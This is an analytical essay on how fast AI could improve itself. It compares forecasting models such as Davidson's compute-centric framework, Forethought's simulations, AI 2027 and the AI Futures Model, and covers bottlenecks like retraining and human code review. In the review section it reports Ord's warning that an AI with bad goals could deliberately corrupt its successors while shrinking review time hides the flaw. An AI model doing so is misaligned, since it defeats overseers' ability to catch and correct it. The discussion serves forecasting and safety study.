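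This meets Ord's condition on round times only if runs can keep getting shorter forever, which they surely can't. But progress could still be very rapid if runs had a minimum length. Suppose the first run takes two months, each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, and no run can take less than a week. After eight runs, which would take a little over seven months in total, the company could train a new model every week.

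Large efficiency gains do happen. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training method more than ten times as efficient as those used for the leading open-weight models. On the same chips, a tenfold gain could cut a 90-day training run to nine days. But if the company used the whole gain for speed, the new model would be no better than the old one.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade slows acceleration. It assumes that, after AI fully automates the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. One more doubling would halve the length of training runs. Overall progress then becomes twice as fast after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration is only about 20% slower. In an extreme case where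 one doubling would otherwise have been enough, two would be needed, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

That estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their runs as progress sped up. Forethought also modelled a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over research while runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

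| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long in these cases, a much larger delay than 20%. Training runs had been getting longer, so the abrupt case deserves at least as much weight as the gradual one. Progress still accelerates in both cases, but retraining makes an explosion within weeks much harder to believe, unless most of the gains come from changes that need no new pretraining.

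### Software, chip design and chip factories

The feedback loop can also run through hardware, but with longer delays. Forethought compares three loops and gives very rough odds that each would accelerate on its own once AI does all the work.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and ways of using models | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
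| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Months to adapt factories, then about a year to make as many chips as already exist | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of factories and chips | Years to build a factory | 80% |

The slowest loop, building chip factories, is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and better robots can build even more. In software, researchers may run short of good ideas. AI progress could therefore surge for some months on software alone, slow down, and speed up again years later when new factories open.

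Solomonoff's example is about the chip-technology loop, where a minimum of three months per doubling looks optimistic. If replacing the existing stock of chips always took a year, computing speed would settle into doubling each year instead of growing sixteenfold.

These delays may shrink. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, and a company could put a few especially good chips straight into its largest training runs. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about 100 times faster than in recent years. It argues this partly from fruit flies, which each have a working brain and whose population can double in days. It admits that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. The example shows that one kind of computer can multiply quickly in nature, which is weak evidence about how fast factories could make chips.

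### How fast can people check the work?

Each round of improvement also has to wait for people to review the code that runs experiments and training. AI has sped up writing code much more than reviewing it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months later. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first started using AI, then kept growing with use.

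Reviewers couldn't keep up. Each handled about twice as many changes as before, and within months AI was reviewing more changes than people were. More and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. A company can also finish twice as many changes a month without finishing each one sooner, but to shorten a round of the feedback loop, it must finish each one sooner too.

The bottleneck is even clearer later in the process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who used every generation of AI coding tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, recorded 180% more batches of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did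 not.

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and later human effort at 0.25, which makes them strong complements. With equal weights on the two, even unlimited AI output would raise the output of a stage by only about 26% if human effort stayed the same.

AI research may suffer less from this than commercial software does. Code for an experiment often has to work only once, for a few people who know what it is for, whereas commercial software has to work for strangers. So the 30% figure probably understates how much AI speeds up experiments. Code that controls a three-month training run is an exception, because a mistake in it can waste the whole run.

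### Taking people out of review

The obvious way to save time is to let AI do the checking. Some companies have even forbidden human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person remain accountable for every change.

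Removing human review saves a larger share of the time when everything else is faster. Suppose a round takes 180 days, with 40 spent on writing code and running experiments, 20 on waiting for human review, 90 on training and 30 on testing. Removing human review saves 11% of that time. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the round takes 36 days, and removing the same 20-day wait saves 56%. The pressure to remove human review will therefore be greatest when AI is improving fastest.

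The evidence on quality is mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rates at which developers reversed changes or had to fix them later stayed flat, even as review shifted from people to AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. In teams that used AI heavily, merged changes rose by 98%, time spent in review by 91% and bugs by 9%. These figures imply fewer bugs per change, although the average change was also much larger.

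But bug counts don't measure all the benefits of review, because reviewers also learn how the program works. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that AI-written code weakens developers' understanding of their own software. A team can lose that understanding without any immediate rise in errors, then discover the loss when something unusual goes wrong and nobody knows where to look.

In AI research, a mistake can also pass from one model to the next. If people need 30 days to find a serious flaw, a company with six-month rounds will usually find it before the next model is finished. With one-week rounds, four more generations may inherit it first. Ord warns that an AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors in this way. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so that outsiders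 can see how quickly the time for catching such problems is shrinking.

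## How long would the last stretch to human level take?

A takeoff could be slow even if each round of improvement is quick, because it might take many rounds to get from an AI that can do some of people's intellectual work to one that can do all of it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long this stretch would last by dividing his estimate of how far AI has to go by his estimate of how fast it will improve.

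The stretch begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Human level here means doing every cognitive task as well as a professional. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that firms could do it within a year if they made it a priority. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI that could automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year. The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% might reflect a single success, such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

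### The distance

Davidson assumed that the algorithms of 2020 could have reached the end point with enough training compute. His best guess for the amount needed was 10^36 arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run he cited. This requirement stays fixed as algorithms improve, but each real operation counts for more, so he measured progress towards it in effective compute.

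The distance that matters for takeoff is the gap between the effective compute needed for 20% of tasks and for 100%. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, and he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. The evidence is thin:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 90,000.
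- Among people, a brain 10% bigger goes with about five more IQ points. Stretched very far, this means that a brain ten times as big would bring about 120 more points, surely enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as big might need 100 times the training compute.
- If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds but needs examples that take a month for the rest, the gap is more than 100,000.

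### The speed

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent. If that product grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap closes in four years.

The gap to human level closes sooner if growth speeds up. If the first tenfold rise takes 12 months and each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before, the four rises take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, or about 2.4 years in all. The table shows how many years other combinations take.

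| Gap in effective compute | Steady 3 times a year | Steady 10 times a year | Steady 30 times a year | 10 times in the first year, then speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 million | 16.8 | 8 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

At a steady rate, widening the gap from four factors of ten to eight doubles the time needed to cross it. In the last column, it adds only about six months. The width of the gap therefore matters much less if the feedback loop is strong.

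Davidson first estimated how fast effective compute would grow without any help from AI. He expected it to grow about fivefold a year once investors recognised AI's potential, partly because companies could devote a rising share of the world's chips to the largest training run. When that share stopped rising, growth would fall to about 2.5-fold a year. Crossing the gap would take about eight years at these rates, or 12 in a simulation with more bottlenecks.

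Including AI's help cut the 12 years to about five. In Davidson's model, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x), the most that Amdahl's law would allow. With almost unlimited AI labour, the multiplier can reach 1/(1−x)³. The exponent of three comes from Davidson's guess about how well tasks can substitute for one another. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

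AI therefore helps little at the start of the gap and a great deal near the end. The simulation applies this to software research, chip research, and the wider economy, whose growth pays for larger training runs.

### Three years, give or take a lot

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. One in ten took less than 0.8 years and one in ten took more than 12.5. The median is below five years partly because the gap can't be wider than the whole distance still to go, so a low requirement rules out a wide gap. Some simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work.

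The length of the last stretch depends most on the compute required for full automation, and second on the gap. A low requirement tends to mean a narrow gap. It also means the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when the stretch begins, so companies can scale up training very quickly. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31 operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

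For a given requirement, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help.

None of this requires a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the forecast to the face of Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

### Letting the economy decide how much to invest

Davidson assumed how fast investment would grow, including a surge once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. An imaginary planner makes people as well off as possible over time by dividing output among consumption, AI chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. Increasing effective compute allows AI to do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

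*GATE* also makes rapid investment expensive. With its default settings for ordinary capital, an economy that invested as much in one year as its entire existing stock would lose about 70% of the money to adjustment costs. These costs rise even more steeply for chips, because the supply chain is hard to expand and a chip factory takes about two years to build. *GATE* also uses Davidson's idea of a gap between the first newly automated tasks and the last, but its default settings imply a wider gap, of about six orders of magnitude.

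Growth is still explosive. Investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025, and the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth above 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They also combined three assumptions that slow growth: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers can't move to tasks that AI has yet to take over. The economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

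The default results are far too aggressive to be forecasts. The planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output, while actual spending was around 0.2%. Output would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They argue that the world may be investing too little, but can't explain why the model and reality differ so much. The model is wrong by a factor of about 100 on the quantity it was built to explain, so its dates deserve little weight. Epoch AI itself describes the results as conditional and more useful for the general pattern of automation than for numbers.

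GATE leaves out data, competition between companies and technological progress outside AI. It also assumes that AI without a body can eventually replace all human labour. Nor can it produce a software intelligence explosion of the usual kind. According to Potlogea and Ho, software could improve that fast in the model only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% a year. GATE is therefore a better guide to whether investment in AI will continue than to how strong the software feedback loop is.

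### Can compute measure the distance?

Both models measure every advance in AI on a single scale of effective compute, but there may be no single amount of compute that human level requires. Extra compute can't always make up for a missing idea. And if an algorithm's value depends on the size of the training run, as the Transformer's does, there is no fixed rate for converting operations with today's algorithms into operations with 2020 algorithms.

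Davidson has partial answers. His requirement allows for some new ideas, because it gives the researchers of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the extra compute. His simulations also cover a very wide range of requirements. In addition, he allows a model to make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when it runs. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought this kind of trade-off could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

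These answers defend the forecast if one of its numbers is wrong, but not if it leaves out an ingredient that more compute can't provide. This is the most damaging objection to the model because the requirement affects the result more than anything else does.

Tasks may also not become automatable in order of how much compute they need. In 2026, AI proved famous theorems but still fell short of a competent employee at drafting a research article. The forecast needs only the total share of automatable work to rise with compute, so the order matters mainly if the last tasks depend on something else, such as records of how people do their jobs. Davidson suggests that a fuller model could measure the gap in data as well as compute. If the missing data took years to collect, the stretch would last longer than his simulations imply, even if chips were plentiful.

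Chess and Go programs took decades to cross the range of human skill, and Davidson counts this among the best arguments for a slow takeoff. He replies that the relevant range is that of people paid to do a task, which is narrower, and that these programs did not speed up their own development.

The last objection is that people take time to adopt AI after it becomes capable. The forecast is about what AI could do, but partial automation speeds up research only if researchers use the AI. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because neither depends on public acceptance. Delays could also make the change feel more abrupt. If AI that can do a fifth of the work takes five years to spread, and AI that can do all of it arrives after three, most people will encounter the more capable AI before the earlier one has had much effect.

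To allow for such delays, Davidson lengthened his estimates by about 30%. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, in case progress jumps. His median stayed at three years, but the middle 80% of his estimates widened to a range of 0.3 to 20 years.

### The 2023 assumptions in late 2026

The inputs to AI have grown much faster than Davidson assumed. The table compares his figures with Epoch AI's, which come from *Trends in AI* and, for spending, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

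| Input | Assumption in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.5 years, then every 2.2 after investment surges | Most estimates are of several times a year |
| Chip performance per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years at first | Has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 |
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles about every 3 years after investment surges | Capital spending at the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, doubling every 1.3 years |
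| Largest training run | Grows about fivefold a year at its fastest, including better algorithms, before AI helps | Has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 from computing power alone |

The largest difference is in algorithmic efficiency, which is also the hardest to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no progress to 50-fold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Even twofold is well above the 1.3-fold that Davidson chose as a cautious assumption.

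If computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold gap closes in about 3.4 years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it closes in 2.4 years. Neither figure includes further acceleration from AI's help. The comparable estimate in 2023 was eight years.

But some of this growth comes from sources that will run out. Longer training runs, which are nearing their useful limit, have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. A chip shortage has already interrupted the growth of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, although companies also found cheaper ways to improve their models.

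The leading companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips forever either. If training compute then grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate for new chips, and algorithms improved threefold a year, the gap would take about 4.6 years to close without more help from AI.

Investment also surged earlier than Davidson assumed. He estimated that AI that could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year. In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at only about $45 billion a year, although revenue is a poor measure of what AI could do. Yet the industry's capital spending was already approaching 1% of world output. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about 90-fold since 2023, to nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An early surge makes the last stretch start sooner but leaves less room to speed up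 during it.

It is much less clear how far AI has got. Davidson's best guesses put the 20% mark at 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, which came out in 2025 and used about 5×10^26 operations. Five years of better algorithms make those operations worth more, but how much more depends on the rate of progress:

- If efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, the run was worth 2×10^27 operations, which is 50,000 times too few.
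- If it tripled every year, the run was worth about 10^29, which is about 800 times too few.
- If it rose tenfold every year, the run was worth 5×10^31, which is only half of what the 20% mark requires.

In the last case, the models of late 2026 should be past the mark and able to take over a fifth of the world's cognitive work with a year's effort. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that none of them met the standard for an employee on its own tasks, though one research group's work is a small sample. The tenfold figure may reflect progress on benchmarks more than at jobs, or the mark may be higher than Davidson guessed. If full automation needs the 10^36 operations he assumed, a higher mark would be closer to full automation, so takeoff would start later but go faster.

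## How far would AI advance after automating its own research?

Davidson's 2023 forecast ends when AI can do all cognitive work. AI may be able to do all of AI companies' research before then, and several newer forecasts start at or near that point. They differ on whether the feedback loop would then speed up or slow down.

### Thirty AIs for every researcher

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. Nobody stops the work to check that it is safe. The company gets no more chips, so progress comes only from better software. Software here means everything except chips, including data and ways of using a finished model.

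Three inputs matter most:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work, compared with 2020–2024. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is how much further training efficiency can rise. The range is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the usual pace.

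The simulation's median estimate is that 900 times the research labour, from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up progress eightfold. In its formula, the extra researchers alone speed up progress only 2.8 times, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. Faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply a speed-up of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious, since weaker AIs would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

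How far AI could advance before reaching its limits is mostly guesswork. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. If training the first AI researcher takes 10^28, matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden guess that learning could then become 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than a person's. Human learning leaves room for improvement because, for example, people see very little data for the size of their brains, and an expert in machine learning spends most of life learning about other things. For comparison, the largest gain they found in Epoch AI's records was 100-fold over three years.

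The median r of 1.2 comes from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4, after two upward adjustments and three downward ones. The simulation assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, is 1. If the true value is lower, a shortage of chips would end the acceleration sooner.

### One run by hand

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. A doubling is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many AIs would. The rule for each step is:

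Length of next doubling = length of this doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra researchers help. At its median of 0.3, twice as many researchers raise the pace by 23%. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, set so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits.

This example uses the median value of every input. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes 11.4 days. They also assume that software supplies half of all AI progress and chips the other half. A year of ordinary progress therefore equals eight doublings of software, and limits 11 years of ordinary progress away are 88 doublings away. r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling. The doubling time is first multiplied by 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), or 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11 days.

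| Doubling | r | Length in days | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 43 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 152 |
| 30th | 0.80 | 11.7 | 287 |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.7 | 356 |

In the median run, progress speeds up for five months and then slows down. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which equals nearly four and a half years of ordinary progress. The initial speed-up alone would have produced 32 doublings, so the feedback loop adds only about a tenth. The first year's progress therefore depends almost entirely on how much faster the work goes on the day the AIs take over the research.

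The loop's effect depends heavily on r. If r starts at 3.6 and the other inputs are unchanged, software makes more than ten years of progress in about three months. If r starts at 0.4, software doubles only about eight times in the year, no more than in an ordinary year.

### Three years of progress or ten?

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In 57% of runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. The figures for progress within four months were 41% and 12%. Three years of progress is the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

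The assumed limits account for much of the difference between three years and ten. Davidson and Houlden spread them evenly between 6 and 16 years of progress away, so 40% of the runs can't reach ten years of progress and none can reach 30. Their conclusion that progress won't be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works therefore follows from their guess about the limits. Someone who thinks software can improve much further has little reason to accept it.

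They also tried two variations. The first allowed for the time it takes to retrain models, which barely changed the results. The second had AI take over research gradually, to answer the objection that earlier AIs would have used up the easy improvements. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%. But because this simulation starts with less advanced software, they also gave it a higher r and more distant limits, so the increase doesn't show that a gradual start makes an explosion larger.

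Assuming a fixed number of chips probably makes the forecast too low. Some other assumptions bias it upward, especially the assumption that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as before without a large extra cost for data.

### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) made a more dramatic forecast. It described in detail how AI might go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Superintelligence here means ability far beyond the best people at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had previously worked at OpenAI. He and his colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

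AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes four milestones. A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research as well as the best person, but faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does all of AI research that way. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best humans at everything.

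The forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of that step. Suppose a step would take people six years, and AI makes research five times as fast at the start and 20 times as fast at the end. The step would then take between about four months and a little over a year.

The forecast assumes strong acceleration. At its median settings, each doubling of research speed takes about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, any number of doublings would fit within 20 months. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimated that their own simulation gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median.

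### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The group behind the scenario, now called the AI Futures Project, published a new model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI from the present through three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire programming staff.
2. AI gets better at research taste until it matches the company's best researcher. It is then a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs people to do its research.
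3. AI keeps improving itself. It becomes a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and later a superintelligence, whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over a typical professional.

The second milestone is easier to reach than the milestone of the same name in *AI 2027*, which also required the AI to be much faster than people and to run in many copies.

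Taste matters so much in this model because experimental compute is scarce. Faster coding lets a company prepare more experiments, but it soon lacks the compute to run them all. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Once AI has taken over the research, the speed of takeoff depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, uses settings under which each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. Each doubling of effective compute makes the AI's chosen experiments about 19% more valuable, but the next doubling takes about 24% more research. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency therefore takes nearly 5% longer than the last. Doubling the value of an experiment, and so the speed of research, takes about four of these doublings, over which the delays compound to 20%.

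Those are median settings, and the uncertainty is wide. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling faster than the last. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

Unlike the other two models, this one includes growth in the company's chip supply, so AI can reach superintelligence even if the software loop is slowing down. With Lifland's settings, 26% of simulations go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. The median is about five years.

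Lifland's own forecast is faster than the model's. He puts the chances at 30% and 60%, with a median of about two years, and Kokotajlo's median is about one and a half years. Lifland's main reasons are that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips. These reasons are sensible, but they make the published medians depend as much on the forecasters' adjustments as on the model.

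| | Davidson and Houlden | *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for takeoff | AI does all AI research | Superhuman coder | Automated Coder |
| Main source of acceleration | More and better AI researchers | AI's speed-up of the work left to do | Better research taste |
| Supply of chips | Fixed | Fixed | Growing |
| Successive doublings at median settings | Of software: 3% shorter at first, longer after about five months | Of research speed: about 30% shorter | Of research speed: 20% longer from taste alone |
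| Main result | 57% chance of three years' progress in one, 18% chance of ten | About a year to superintelligence in the scenario | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year, 43% within three |

The entries in the last row aren't directly comparable. Making three years of progress in one year would be an extraordinary acceleration, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project also objects to measuring software by the number of parallel researchers it is worth, and considers research taste a more natural unit. The objection is reasonable, because a much better researcher can have ideas that no number of ordinary ones would. But taste is harder to measure, and the model needs an estimate of how fast taste improves. The forecasters based theirs on how quickly AI has crossed the human range on other tasks.

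### How much of the result is judgement?

All three forecasts use many guesses. In December 2025, the AI 2027 team added a disclaimer to its *Timelines Forecast*, which covers the period before the superhuman coder, saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The team argues that there is too little evidence to do without judgement, and that a model at least shows which guesses produce the answer and lets other people change them.

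Showing the workings helped expose mistakes. The 2025 timelines model had assumed, without its makers noticing, that steady growth in software efficiency wouldn't get harder to sustain. It also contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The new model put the superhuman coder about five years later, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. Two of those years came from a lower estimate of that speedup. The AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. This suggests that the next improvement could move the dates by years again.

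Another criticism concerns the shape of the curves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

If the horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time, it becomes infinite after 40 months. With a 5% reduction, this takes 80 months. Yet the first five doublings take about 16 months in the first case and 18 in the second, so a forecaster could hardly tell the two curves apart from a year of data. Any date forecast that early would therefore depend mostly on the forecaster's judgement about which curve to use.

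The forecasters reply that the horizon has to reach infinity eventually if AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length. That may be true, but it doesn't establish when that will happen. When Kokotajlo removed the extra acceleration, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030. After the Automated Coder arrives, the time horizon no longer affects the model's results, so this criticism applies more to when takeoff starts than to how long it lasts.

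In August 2026 the AI Futures Project accepted that the time horizon was a weak foundation and added two alternatives, the revenue of the leading AI company and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, putting the Automated Coder at around May 2028. If programmers were really only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be about a year later.

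All three methods gave him similar dates, which he found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. The project says its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### Forecasts without a model

In a 2025 METR pilot study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8%.

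Davidson and Houlden's 57% for a similar acceleration is much higher than these figures, but it is conditional on AI having already automated the research. If full automation were the only way to triple the growth rate, and the 57% were correct, the experts' answer would imply about a 35% chance of full automation by 2029 and the superforecasters' answer about 14%. More chips or partial automation could also contribute, so the implied chances should be somewhat lower. Both groups' answers are therefore compatible with the 57%, and the disagreement may be over how soon AI will be able to do the research.

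In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark has better access to evidence than most outside forecasters, but he also works for a company whose value depends on rapid progress. He was forecasting whether the self-improvement loop can run without people, and we can infer little from that about how fast it would go.

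### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier throughout 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than either expected. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

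The August revision changed the dates only slightly, but it made takeoff somewhat slower because it now included the time needed to train new AI models. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, worried that other delays had been overlooked. He gave a 25% chance that such a delay would make takeoff last at least six months.

The forecasts changed most in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the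 group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste as a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times, which gives February 2027. That last result deserves the least trust because it relies on simulations they had thought very unlikely. Under even the most aggressive version of the model, so large a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. A miss that large may mean there is something wrong with the model's structure as well as its inputs. They looked for the fault but came to no firm conclusion.

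Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research has sped up but disputes the inference from that to superintelligence. METR studied work inside an AI company, and its findings don't show whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at every other kind of work. If that depends on collecting data from other fields, it could take much longer. The AI Futures Model can't settle this, because it converts ability at AI research into general ability using what its makers call a very rough translation. Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic probably increased its experimental compute faster than usual, which would mean AI caused less of the speed-up.

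Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not all as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The same article reports that Dwarkesh Patel, one of the sceptics about data, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

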